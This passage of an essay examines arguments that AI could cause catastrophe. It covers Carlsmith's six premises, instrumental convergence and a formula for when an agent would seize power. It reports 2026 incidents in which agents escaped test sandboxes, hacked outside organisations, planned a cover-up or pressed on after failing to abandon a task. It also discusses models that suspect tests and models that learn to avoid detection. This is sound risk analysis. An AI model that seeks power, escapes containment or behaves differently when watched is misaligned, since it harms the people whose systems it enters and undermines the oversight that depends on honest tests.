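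The claim about interaction is that two problems together do much more harm than the sum of the harm each would do alone. For example, suppose that a cyberattack alone would do 10 units of damage and a disinformation campaign 5. If the disinformation doubles the time needed to restore services, and so doubles the damage from the attack, the total is 25 instead of 15. Bales describes four ways AI could make society worse at coping with problems in general. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, constant emergencies could exhaust institutions, rich people could buy protection and lose interest in solving the problems, and disinformation could prevent agreement on what the problems are.

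In Bales's model, the final step to catastrophe could take three forms. Power could become concentrated in a few states or companies. People could gradually hand most decisions to AI systems that compete for narrow goals. Or a weakened society could fail to stop AI agents from seizing power. Bales calls all three speculative. The weak point of the first is again permanence, because elites would have to keep their power for a very long time.

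*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI could make an existential catastrophe more likely even if no single harm it caused would destroy civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this kind of contributor a risk factor. As an example with invented numbers, suppose AI-driven disinformation had a 40% chance of becoming severe, and severe disinformation raised the existential risk from pandemics from 1% to 1.5%. Disinformation would then add 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2 percentage points, to total existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace similar links from AI to nuclear war and climate change. They also say that a stable, repressive autocracy could itself be an existential catastrophe, but they don't estimate how likely one is.

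Software that modifies behaviour could contribute to a catastrophe by weakening social cohesion, meaning people's willingness to cooperate and make sacrifices for one another. A social network designed to keep people online longer may promote whatever makes them angriest. Governments could use automated accounts to isolate critics at home or divide rival countries. A divided society would find it harder to regulate the software, and might eventually suffer civil war or economic collapse. Nations have collapsed after losing their cohesion, but the evidence that ranking software causes such a loss is weaker. When Guess and colleagues changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months, polarisation did not measurably change. If one nation collapsed, the rest of humanity could still recover, unless the collapse led to something worse, such as a nuclear war.

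In arguments about entrenched rule, surveillance helps make a state too strong for anyone to challenge, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario it destroys trust and leaves states too weak to cope. The same evidence therefore cannot simply count in favour of both. However, Bales suggests that a weak state could fall to a coup that then produces a strong one. Something like this happened in Germany, where economic collapse and political violence helped bring the Nazis to power in 1933. Their rule lasted twelve years, killed millions of people and ended only when the armies of other countries defeated them.

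## The case that misaligned agents could cause a catastrophe

Unlike a human dictator, an AI system that took power for itself might never face a mutiny or a succession. This is one reason some researchers fear misaligned agents more than any human regime. But they have to explain why software built to do useful work would seek power, and how it could succeed.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument as six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith estimated the probability that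 each premise would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
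| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He treated the numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

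In the fourth row, the chance of damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas is 14%. That would be a disaster but not necessarily a global catastrophe, since one estimate put Covid's cost to the United States alone at $16 trillion. The sixth premise is needed because people could lose all power and still be alive. Carlsmith counts this as an existential catastrophe because humanity could no longer choose its own future. He accepts that sharing power with AI systems may one day be right, if people choose it knowingly.

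Multiplying many probabilities can mislead. Few people will give any premise 99%, so every extra premise tends to lower the final estimate. The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed the report, argues that its structure biases estimates downwards because it breaks down how a catastrophe could happen rather than what it would take to make one extremely unlikely. If a catastrophe needs six things to happen and each has a 60% chance, its probability is 0.6^6, or about 5%. But if safety needs five things to go right and each has a 90% chance, the probability that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Both sets of guesses look reasonable, so the choice of structure can greatly change the estimate.

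Carlsmith also thought he might be overestimating the risk, because detailed stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried.

### Why different goals favour the same means

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people switching it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Money, computing power and information are also useful for very different goals, such as curing a disease or winning a lawsuit. Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. He also lists preventing changes to one's goals as such a means, because an agent will stop pursuing its current goal if someone gives it a different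 one.

A simple calculation shows why an agent might have reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose that switching it off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on allows it to choose among nine others. If we rank the ten outcomes at random to represent its goals, there is a 90% chance that its favourite is one it can reach only by staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021. But developers don't pick goals at random, so the calculation is better evidence about possible goals than about the goals that training will produce.

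OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but the hiders learned to lock a ramp away before the seekers could use it. This is a small example of agents seeking control over resources because it helped them achieve a different goal, although nobody had tried to train them to avoid doing so.

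Even an agent that would benefit from power might not try to seize it, because it might fail. It has a reason to try if:

q × (G − D) + (1 − q) × F > B

Here q is the agent's chance of success, G is how much success would advance its goals, and D is how bad it considers the harm to people. F is the value to the agent of failing, and B is the value to it of continuing to behave. If G = 100, F = 0 and B = 10, an agent that doesn't care about people at all (D = 0) has a reason to try once its chance of success exceeds 10%. If D is 60, the chance must exceed 25%. If D is 95, the agent has no reason to try, however capable it becomes.

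An agent could therefore behave perfectly while it is weak and act against people once it is strong, without any change in its goals. Carlsmith likewise argues that systems with long-term objectives might behave well for years after deployment because seizing power is not yet worth the risk. The formula assumes that an agent weighs outcomes consistently, which may describe today's language models poorly.

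Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that arguments for a takeover tend to neglect what the formula calls D. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even if power would be useful to an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone that it will accept the ruin of humanity to get it. An agent would accept that only if it cared far too little about people losing control, or valued something else enough to outweigh the harm. Most misalignment is not like this. For example, an AI system that attached slightly too much importance to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but almost harmless.

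Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People hold back in large part because seizing power is difficult, and it might be easy for a very capable agent. This answers the observation that most humans aren't power-hungry, but not Thorstad's point about an agent that cares enough about people. The main question is whether training will reliably produce such agents.

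### Whether training can produce the right values

Bengio and colleagues describe systems that satisfy the letter of their reward and systems that carry the wrong goal into a new situation. Both failures have occurred in small experiments, several of which Thorstad recounts. An agent whose reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to seek the keys themselves, and in a place full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

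Thorstad doubts that such cases tell us much about advanced systems, because the agents in them were very simple and language models understand what people mean. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that was told to cure cancer quickly and gave everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, which was not the best model, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can recognise an outrageous plan when asked about it, but weaker evidence of what a model will do several hours into a difficult task, when nobody has asked a moral question and the harmful step looks like another way to finish the job. The break-ins of 2026 are a better test of how models behave in that situation.

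### What agents can do, and why companies want them

Carlsmith's first two premises look much stronger now than they did in 2021. The research organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they grow about tenfold in a year.

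The trend is more reliable than any single figure. METR's time horizons depend on how long each task takes a human, which is uncertain for tasks that few people have completed successfully. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

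Models do worse on tasks whose success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ordinary work is also messier than a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October the company's agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. This suggests a time horizon of a few hours inside the company, far below 27 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in real workplaces, and that the gap is growing. He is probably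 right about current abilities, but a success rate that doubles in seven months is still rapid progress. Carlsmith's first premise requires only that agents can plan and can beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power.

There is now little doubt that companies have strong incentives to build planning agents. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. To keep their best coding agents for three months, researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Carlsmith had put a 20% chance on companies having no strong reason to build planning agents, perhaps because collections of specialised tools would do the work instead.

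Agents also help build their successors. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers still directed the work.

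### Break-ins during tests

The best evidence on the third and fourth premises, which are about behaviour, comes from accidents. OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face began as a test of hacking ability. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agents that escaped were looking for the answers to that test.

Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. They also lacked the safeguards Anthropic adds before release. In most cases the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in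 these four cases, whereas investigators concluded that OpenAI's agents had planned a cover-up.

The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had accidentally made its own task impossible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model tried eight times to abandon the task, could not, and looked for another way to finish. It then gained access to an outsider's machine and viewed one person's private information. Only 1% of the passages in its written reasoning mentioned the possibility that the machine belonged to an unrelated organisation. This case worried Anthropic less than the other three because the model had first tried to stop.

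A model's false belief that it is in an exercise cannot explain every incident. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

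The frequency of such behaviour is hard to estimate. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test runs found six in which a model had entered a real system, or one in 23,500. But a model could not attack anyone unless it reached the internet, so the rate among models that had the opportunity could be much higher. A later search of about 481 million records found no other incident as serious. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic urged caution about its first three cases because they were not a controlled comparison. It added that a model recognised its target was real and stopped without being prompted in only one of the three.

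In 2021, Carlsmith listed examples of what power-seeking by AI might look like, and the first two were breaking out of a contained environment and hacking. Agents have now done both in order to finish an exercise. Instrumental convergence would suggest that agents would use such means, but an agent with a lasting drive to take over would try to gain access or resources across many unrelated tasks, and would try to keep them afterwards. Anthropic's diagnosis of recklessness doesn't include anything like that.

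A reckless agent running a power grid could still be very dangerous. But Carlsmith distinguishes accidental damage, such as that from a nuclear meltdown, from damage done by an agent that works against the people trying to stop it. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but an agent could also hide or copy itself to avoid being stopped. The takeover argument depends on agents actively resisting correction, and a model that recklessly bypasses obstacles to complete a test provides only limited evidence of that.

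### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic's next model appeared to be much safer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used material from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. If this result carries over to real use, Anthropic removed most of the problem within months.

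Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 30% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will measure a rate of 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 30%, or about 2%. In real use, where it might rarely suspect a test, the rate could be close to 30%. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but a low score no longer rules it out.

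Models can also behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. In the break-ins, models did harm partly because they treated real systems as part of an exercise. A model that often doubts whether its surroundings are real may behave unusually well in a test of its values and carelessly in a test of its hacking skills, so both results are a poor guide to how it would act elsewhere.

### AI as an ordinary technology

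The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as a rival species. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares it to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society because organisations had to change how they worked. The paper also distinguishes capability from power. A highly capable AI system may control nothing important until people put it in charge, and it will normally have to prove reliable in less important jobs first. Companies can also use familiar precautions, such as limiting what each program can access, monitoring it and keeping a way to shut it down. On this view, people can control AI systems without first giving them perfect values.

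Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this well. The gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's workplace is the kind of friction they describe. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America, that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. The break-ins also depended on ordinary security failures. Many of the remedies listed in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* are equally ordinary, including stronger isolation, fewer accounts with access to sensitive data, and alerts when a model tries to get out.

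But the agents obtained access to Hugging Face that no human had decided to give them, so a long probation in unimportant jobs would not have helped. Skill at hacking turns capability into power more directly than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Defenders can use AI too, and the outcome may depend on whether they find and fix weaknesses faster than agents exploit them. Slow adoption is also less reassuring when the first companies to adopt agents are those building the next generation of AI.

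### Whether agents would leave people alone

Another objection is that powerful species rarely set out to exterminate weaker ones. Humans protect bees because they pollinate crops, keep away from jellyfish, and hardly ever think about plankton. Groups of humans with conflicting goals often trade or divide up territory, since fighting uses up resources and even a weak opponent can do a lot of damage when desperate. Greater capability would make it easier for AI systems to destroy us, but it would also make it easier for them to cooperate with us or get what they need elsewhere. So even misaligned systems might usually leave people alone.

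The biological argument usefully counters the idea that conflicting goals must lead to war, but it works less well as a prediction. Most pairs of species coexist because they don't want the same things, so their coexistence is weak evidence about two groups that both want land and electricity. Cooperation lasts while the weaker side has something to offer, and humans' treatment of horses is a discouraging example. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. People didn't hate the animals, but tractors and cars had replaced them. People who make the biological argument generally concede that human indifference has also wiped out many rainforest species that were in the way.

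As one side gets stronger, it also has less to lose from fighting. A weak group is safest when it can retaliate, but the threat of retaliation deters less as the gap in power widens. In the earlier formula, q rises and the penalty for failing matters less.

The risk also depends on the number of AI systems. If there were 50 very capable systems with different goals, and each had an independent 2% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one was hostile would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. One hostile system would not necessarily win, because the other 49 might help to stop it. But copies of the same model share the same faults, so if the world relied on a few models, there would be fewer independent systems to help than the number running suggests.

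### Whether early failures would lead to correction

Perhaps the most practical reason for optimism is that smaller failures would alert people before a disastrous one. Carlsmith expects a good number of these *warning shots*, which is one reason he gives the fourth premise only 65%. The break-ins of 2026 are a fair example. Anthropic responded by pausing some of its testing, improving its security and assigning 150 product engineers to the work. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR. OpenAI moved more researchers to safety.

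The same events show how correction can fail. Anthropic knew about the faults before it learned of the break-ins, because it had described both motivated reasoning and harmful single-mindedness in the reports that accompany its new models. It had released the models anyway, presumably because they were useful and the faults seemed tolerable. This is close to Carlsmith's third premise, which concerns systems that look attractive to deploy despite their problems. Anthropic also missed the January incident in its first search and did not discover it until August, so for seven months the incident could not serve as a warning.

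Competition makes a strong response harder to sustain. After the incidents, Amodei called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. If AI also speeds up its own development, companies will have less time to learn from each failure before the next model arrives.

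When developers penalise visible misbehaviour, a model may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better, because either would improve its score. With most technologies, people can recover from such a mistake and try again, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to do so. Gradual, correctable failures therefore make the takeover scenario less likely only if people can still tell a repaired model from one that hides its faults.

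### How much of the argument rests on forecasts

If we treat Carlsmith's first two premises as certain and keep his other numbers, the product rises from 5% to about 10% (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). Someone who accepts that such agents are arriving decades before 2070 might also change the later numbers, but the calculation shows how much observation can raise the estimate, since people have watched agents become more capable and companies become dependent on them. They have also seen training leave faults in models that companies then released, which partly supports the third premise but doesn't show that the faults can't be fixed.

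No misaligned agent has come anywhere near causing $1 trillion of damage, so the fourth premise remains a forecast, and the fifth is more speculative. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every link in such a chain needs its own evidence. An account of extinction has to explain why people fail to intervene, and then why scattered populations in very different conditions all fail to survive or adapt. A permanent loss of power faces fewer biological obstacles and might come about through gradual dependence on AI, but an account of it still has to explain why people could never regain control.

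Forecasters disagree about how soon this could happen. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz thinks it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control during 2027. Both are extrapolating from current trends, and neither has observed an agent that persistently aims to gain power. It would be evidence of that aim if, across many unrelated tasks, agents kept access they no longer needed or resisted shutdown when they had no reason to suspect a test.

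## Systems that combine prediction and agency

The protest score and the billing agent are easy to tell apart because an official acts on the score, while the agent acts by itself. Many real products predict behaviour and also take some actions themselves. The table compares five systems, beginning with one that only predicts.

| System | What it predicts | What it pursues | Who intends the harm |
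|---|---|---|---|
| Click predictor on a news site | Whether a reader will open a story | Nothing | Usually nobody |
| Welfare-fraud score | Whether a claim is fraudulent | Nothing, although officials use it to choose whom to investigate | Usually nobody |
| Recommender trained on long-term engagement | What will keep a user watching | As much viewing as possible over months | Possibly nobody, since the company only wants the viewing |
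| Obedient agent that compiles files on dissidents | Who wrote an anonymous post, and whom that person knows | The task its user set | The official who set the task |
| Misaligned agent with access to population data | How a particular person will react to a message, a bribe or a threat | A goal nobody gave it | No human |

The welfare score is an ordinary predictive system, but its users may not wish to hurt anyone. The Dutch tax authority used such a score, with foreign nationality as a risk factor, to select childcare-benefit claims for checking. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

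The obedient agent is a bigger problem for the division between predictive systems and misaligned agents. It plans and acts through tools, so it is clearly an agent, but it isn't misaligned, because it does exactly what its user wants. Research that makes agents more reliable would make this one better at secret police work. Its harms belong with those of surveillance, even though an agent causes them. To know which remedy might work, we therefore have to ask whether a person intends the harm as well as whether the system acts by itself.

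Even the second question has no clear answer. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its *affordances* (the range of actions open to it). A recommender has very limited affordances, since it can only choose what to show next, but it makes that choice thousands of times for the same person.

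### How a recommender can learn to change people

Suppose a video site recommends one video a day to a user called Ana. She clicks on half the videos in a varied selection. At first she would click on 40% of conspiracy videos, but ten days of them would make her a fan who clicks on 80%. Software that picks whatever she is most likely to click on today will choose from the varied selection.

Now suppose the developers reward the software for Ana's total clicks over 100 days. The varied selection earns 50 clicks, while the conspiracy videos earn 10 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.8, or 76. Software trained by *reinforcement learning*, which means learning by trial and error to increase total reward, will tend to settle on the conspiracy videos once it has tried both strategies on enough users. It can do this without any concept of a conspiracy theory or of changing someone's mind, because it only has to learn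 that certain early choices lead to more clicks later.

Stuart Russell made this argument in 2019. In a passage that Shmueli and Tafti quote, he wrote that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He thought that people with extreme political views would be especially predictable.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the general problem of auto-induced distributional shift, a change in an algorithm's incoming data that the algorithm itself causes. Such a shift can be beneficial, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. The concern is that a learning algorithm may use it to make its own task easier.

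To test for this, the researchers had a program guess two random numbers each round. Both numbers averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for the second number made the first number perfectly predictable in the next round. If each number normally has a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to that error but removes all of the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

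Ordinary learners did not exploit this opportunity and kept guessing zero. The researchers then added population-based training, a tuning method that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often began to guess high. The scoring rule had not changed, but selection favoured learners whose earlier guesses had made later rounds easier. In a related test, a standard learning method produced similar behaviour in three of five runs without this selection.

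The researchers saw the same pattern on a simulated news site, where showing a story increased readers' interest in its topic and readers who disliked the top story came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. This happened only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that the problem may grow with ability. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the guessing game but not on the news site. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on readers into the simulation, so their results concern what a learner does with such influence, not how much of it real recommenders have.

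Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested reinforcement learning on simulated users whose tastes could change. A recommender rewarded only for immediate engagement scored 5.71 on engagement, while one rewarded for engagement over time scored 7.49, or 31% more. Judged by the tastes the users had started with, the short-term recommender's recommendations scored 1.99, while the long-term one's scored −0.08, meaning they had essentially no value by those original tastes.

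The researchers also trained a version that lost points for recommending content users would not have liked with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed on a random feed. It scored 6.21 by users' original tastes, but its engagement fell to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues consider this drop slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree, because 5.28 is 30% below the unrestricted system's engagement.

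Researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens in practice. YouTube and Meta have both used reinforcement learning in their recommenders, so the incentive is real. But Guess and colleagues detected no effect on political attitudes when they removed the ranking from Facebook and Instagram. A recommender can only gain from steering people if it has performative power over them, and it may have much more power over their taste in videos than over their politics.

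### Predictors as the safer kind of AI

If rewarding a system for consequences is what makes it behave like an agent, developers could build powerful predictors that never receive such rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would explain data and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without trying to bring anything about. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it to check the actions that an agent proposes and block the dangerous ones. The proposal treats prediction as a safeguard, which is nearly the opposite of Véliz's position.

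*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training would work. Most text enters the data as a record of who said what. An old advertisement claiming that smoking is harmless is recorded as a tobacco company's claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This should stop it from simply imitating people, including their lies and ambitions. Training also compares its predictions only with a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after a prediction is released can count in the predictor's favour. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the research organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded, illustrates the danger of a predictor making its own predictions come true with the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly for Brazil. The training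 would not reward the predictor for doing this.

The 2026 paper also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same error, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These values are invented, and the result depends on how strong the case is that the real ones are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious disaster would require many coordinated false assurances that something is safe. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. Both arguments seem reasonable, but they concern a design that LawZero has not yet built at full scale.

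Even an honest prediction can affect what happens. Suppose a trusted system forecasts whether a bank will fail this month. If it announces a 2% chance of failure, depositors leave their money in and the bank survives. If it announces 95%, they rush to withdraw and the bank collapses. Either forecast would look accurate afterwards, so whatever determines which one the system gives also determines whether the bank survives.

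The 2025 paper suggests asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The forecast then no longer depends on its own effects, but depositors who hear it get a forecast for a world in which they didn't. Under the 2026 design, the predictor estimates the effect of each possible announcement, and separate software chooses among those that would come true if announced, using explicit rules that people can inspect. This keeps the choice out of the predictor but gives whoever writes the rules considerable power over banks.

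Critics also doubt that a predictor would remain only a predictor. In 2011, the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky defended "tool AI" with the example of Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but doesn't drive anyone there. In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen replies that people would rather be driven than given directions. Requiring human approval also slows a system down. If a person's checks take half the time of each trade, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of trading, and a firm that removes the person will outcompete firms that keep one. People may also stop adding anything useful. From about 2007, chess games between teams that combined humans and programs were increasingly decided by human mistakes.

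Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what data to collect. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to science, where separating a cause from a correlation often takes an experiment. One reader replied that human writing already contains a lot of reliable causal knowledge. A predictor could also suggest experiments for people to run, though this would be slower. The post adds that if someone asks a predictor how to cure cancer, the best answer may include building an agent to do it.

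Bengio largely accepts that predictors can become agents. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues explains how a malicious user could turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened. In April 2026 Bengio told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the world is demanding agents, and that he was now designing one on top of the predictor. For each possible action, the agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely the action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. He expects similar mathematical guarantees to apply. The proposal, which was an alternative to agents, has therefore also become a way to build safer ones.

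None of this protects people from the predictor's owner. Bengio told Wiblin that the guarantees do not cover bad uses by bad people. The system withholds an answer if releasing it would make a harmful outcome too likely, and its designers decide which outcomes count as harmful. LawZero gives the example of a user asking whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. A police ministry that ran its own copy could mark protests as harmful but not arrests. It would then have honest, well-calibrated estimates of who is likely to protest, which is what Zuboff and Véliz fear.

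### How each danger feeds the other

A list of suspects is not much use to the police unless someone investigates them. In the earlier example, screening a country of 50 million for protest organisers flagged about 505,000 people. If one officer needed a day for each, the work would occupy about 2,300 officers for a year. In the Swiss location experiment, each search took 17 minutes and cost $2.24. At that rate, a thousand AI agents working at once would get through the list in six days for about $1.1 million. Compiling a full file would take longer than finding a name, but even if it cost ten times as much, a state could easily afford the $11 million.

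This shortage of labour has protected people more than they may realise. London is full of cameras, but Ball points out that nobody watches most of the footage. His imagined crackdown uses hundreds of fake residents, each of which builds up months of ordinary posts first. Human infiltrators can do this too, but only in small numbers, and some change sides. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that people still enjoy their liberal rights only through "the good fortune of incompetence". AI companies can refuse to let their models do such work, but a government can download a model whose weights are public and remove its safeguards.

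Surveillance would in turn help a misaligned agent. Until robots can do most physical work, an agent trying to gain power would need people. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues suggests that it could covertly influence leaders and public opinion, pay individuals or companies to carry out tasks, or hack critical infrastructure. Records on a whole population might not make its propaganda much more persuasive, since personal data added very little in the British experiments on persuasion. But the agent might only need to bribe or blackmail one person, such as an engineer with access to a data centre and large gambling debts, or an official with an affair to hide. Finding such people mostly means searching records, which software does well. Predicting who will accept a bribe is harder, and each wrong guess could expose the agent.

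A state that used AI agents to watch its population would make it easier for those agents to control people if they turned out to be misaligned. The agents would already have access to the cameras and files, and perhaps the authority to order arrests, so they would not have to build a system of control themselves.

### Surveillance as protection

Fear of dangerous technology can also lead people to argue for more surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. The few people who wanted to destroy a city could then have done so. He argues that if someone discovers a technology like that, civilisation may need extremely effective policing to survive. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI screens the recordings and alerts human officers.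 He does not recommend introducing this system now, and he warns that it could help a despot.

Such a system would have to be almost perfect. Suppose 80 people in the world would use the weapon, and the monitoring has a 99% chance of stopping each of them. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55%. Reducing this to 1% would require a success rate of about 99.99% against each person. And if the software wrongly flagged 1% of the other eight billion people, officers would have 80 million innocent suspects.

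In Véliz and Green, Véliz objects to the general idea, which she attributes to "some philosophers". She says that total surveillance would itself be a totalitarian state, and that such states tend to murder at least some groups of people, for whom that is an existential risk. Her complaint that the proposal's supporters never mention this is unfair to Bostrom, but his argument does depend on the technology making devastation close to certain. Someone who thinks devastation is merely possible would have to weigh that risk against the danger of entrenched rule, which the tags would make much worse.

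The tags are also poorly suited to guarding against misaligned agents. They monitor people, but an agent could copy itself between servers without any human action for the tags to detect. They might stop a person from deliberately releasing a dangerous agent, but they would not stop a well-meaning company from training one by mistake.

### Losing power without a tyrant or a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a third route to catastrophe, which requires neither a ruler who wants total control nor a machine that seeks power. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well, partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on their work. A government that starves its workers, for example, will soon lose its tax revenue and its soldiers. In the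 United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

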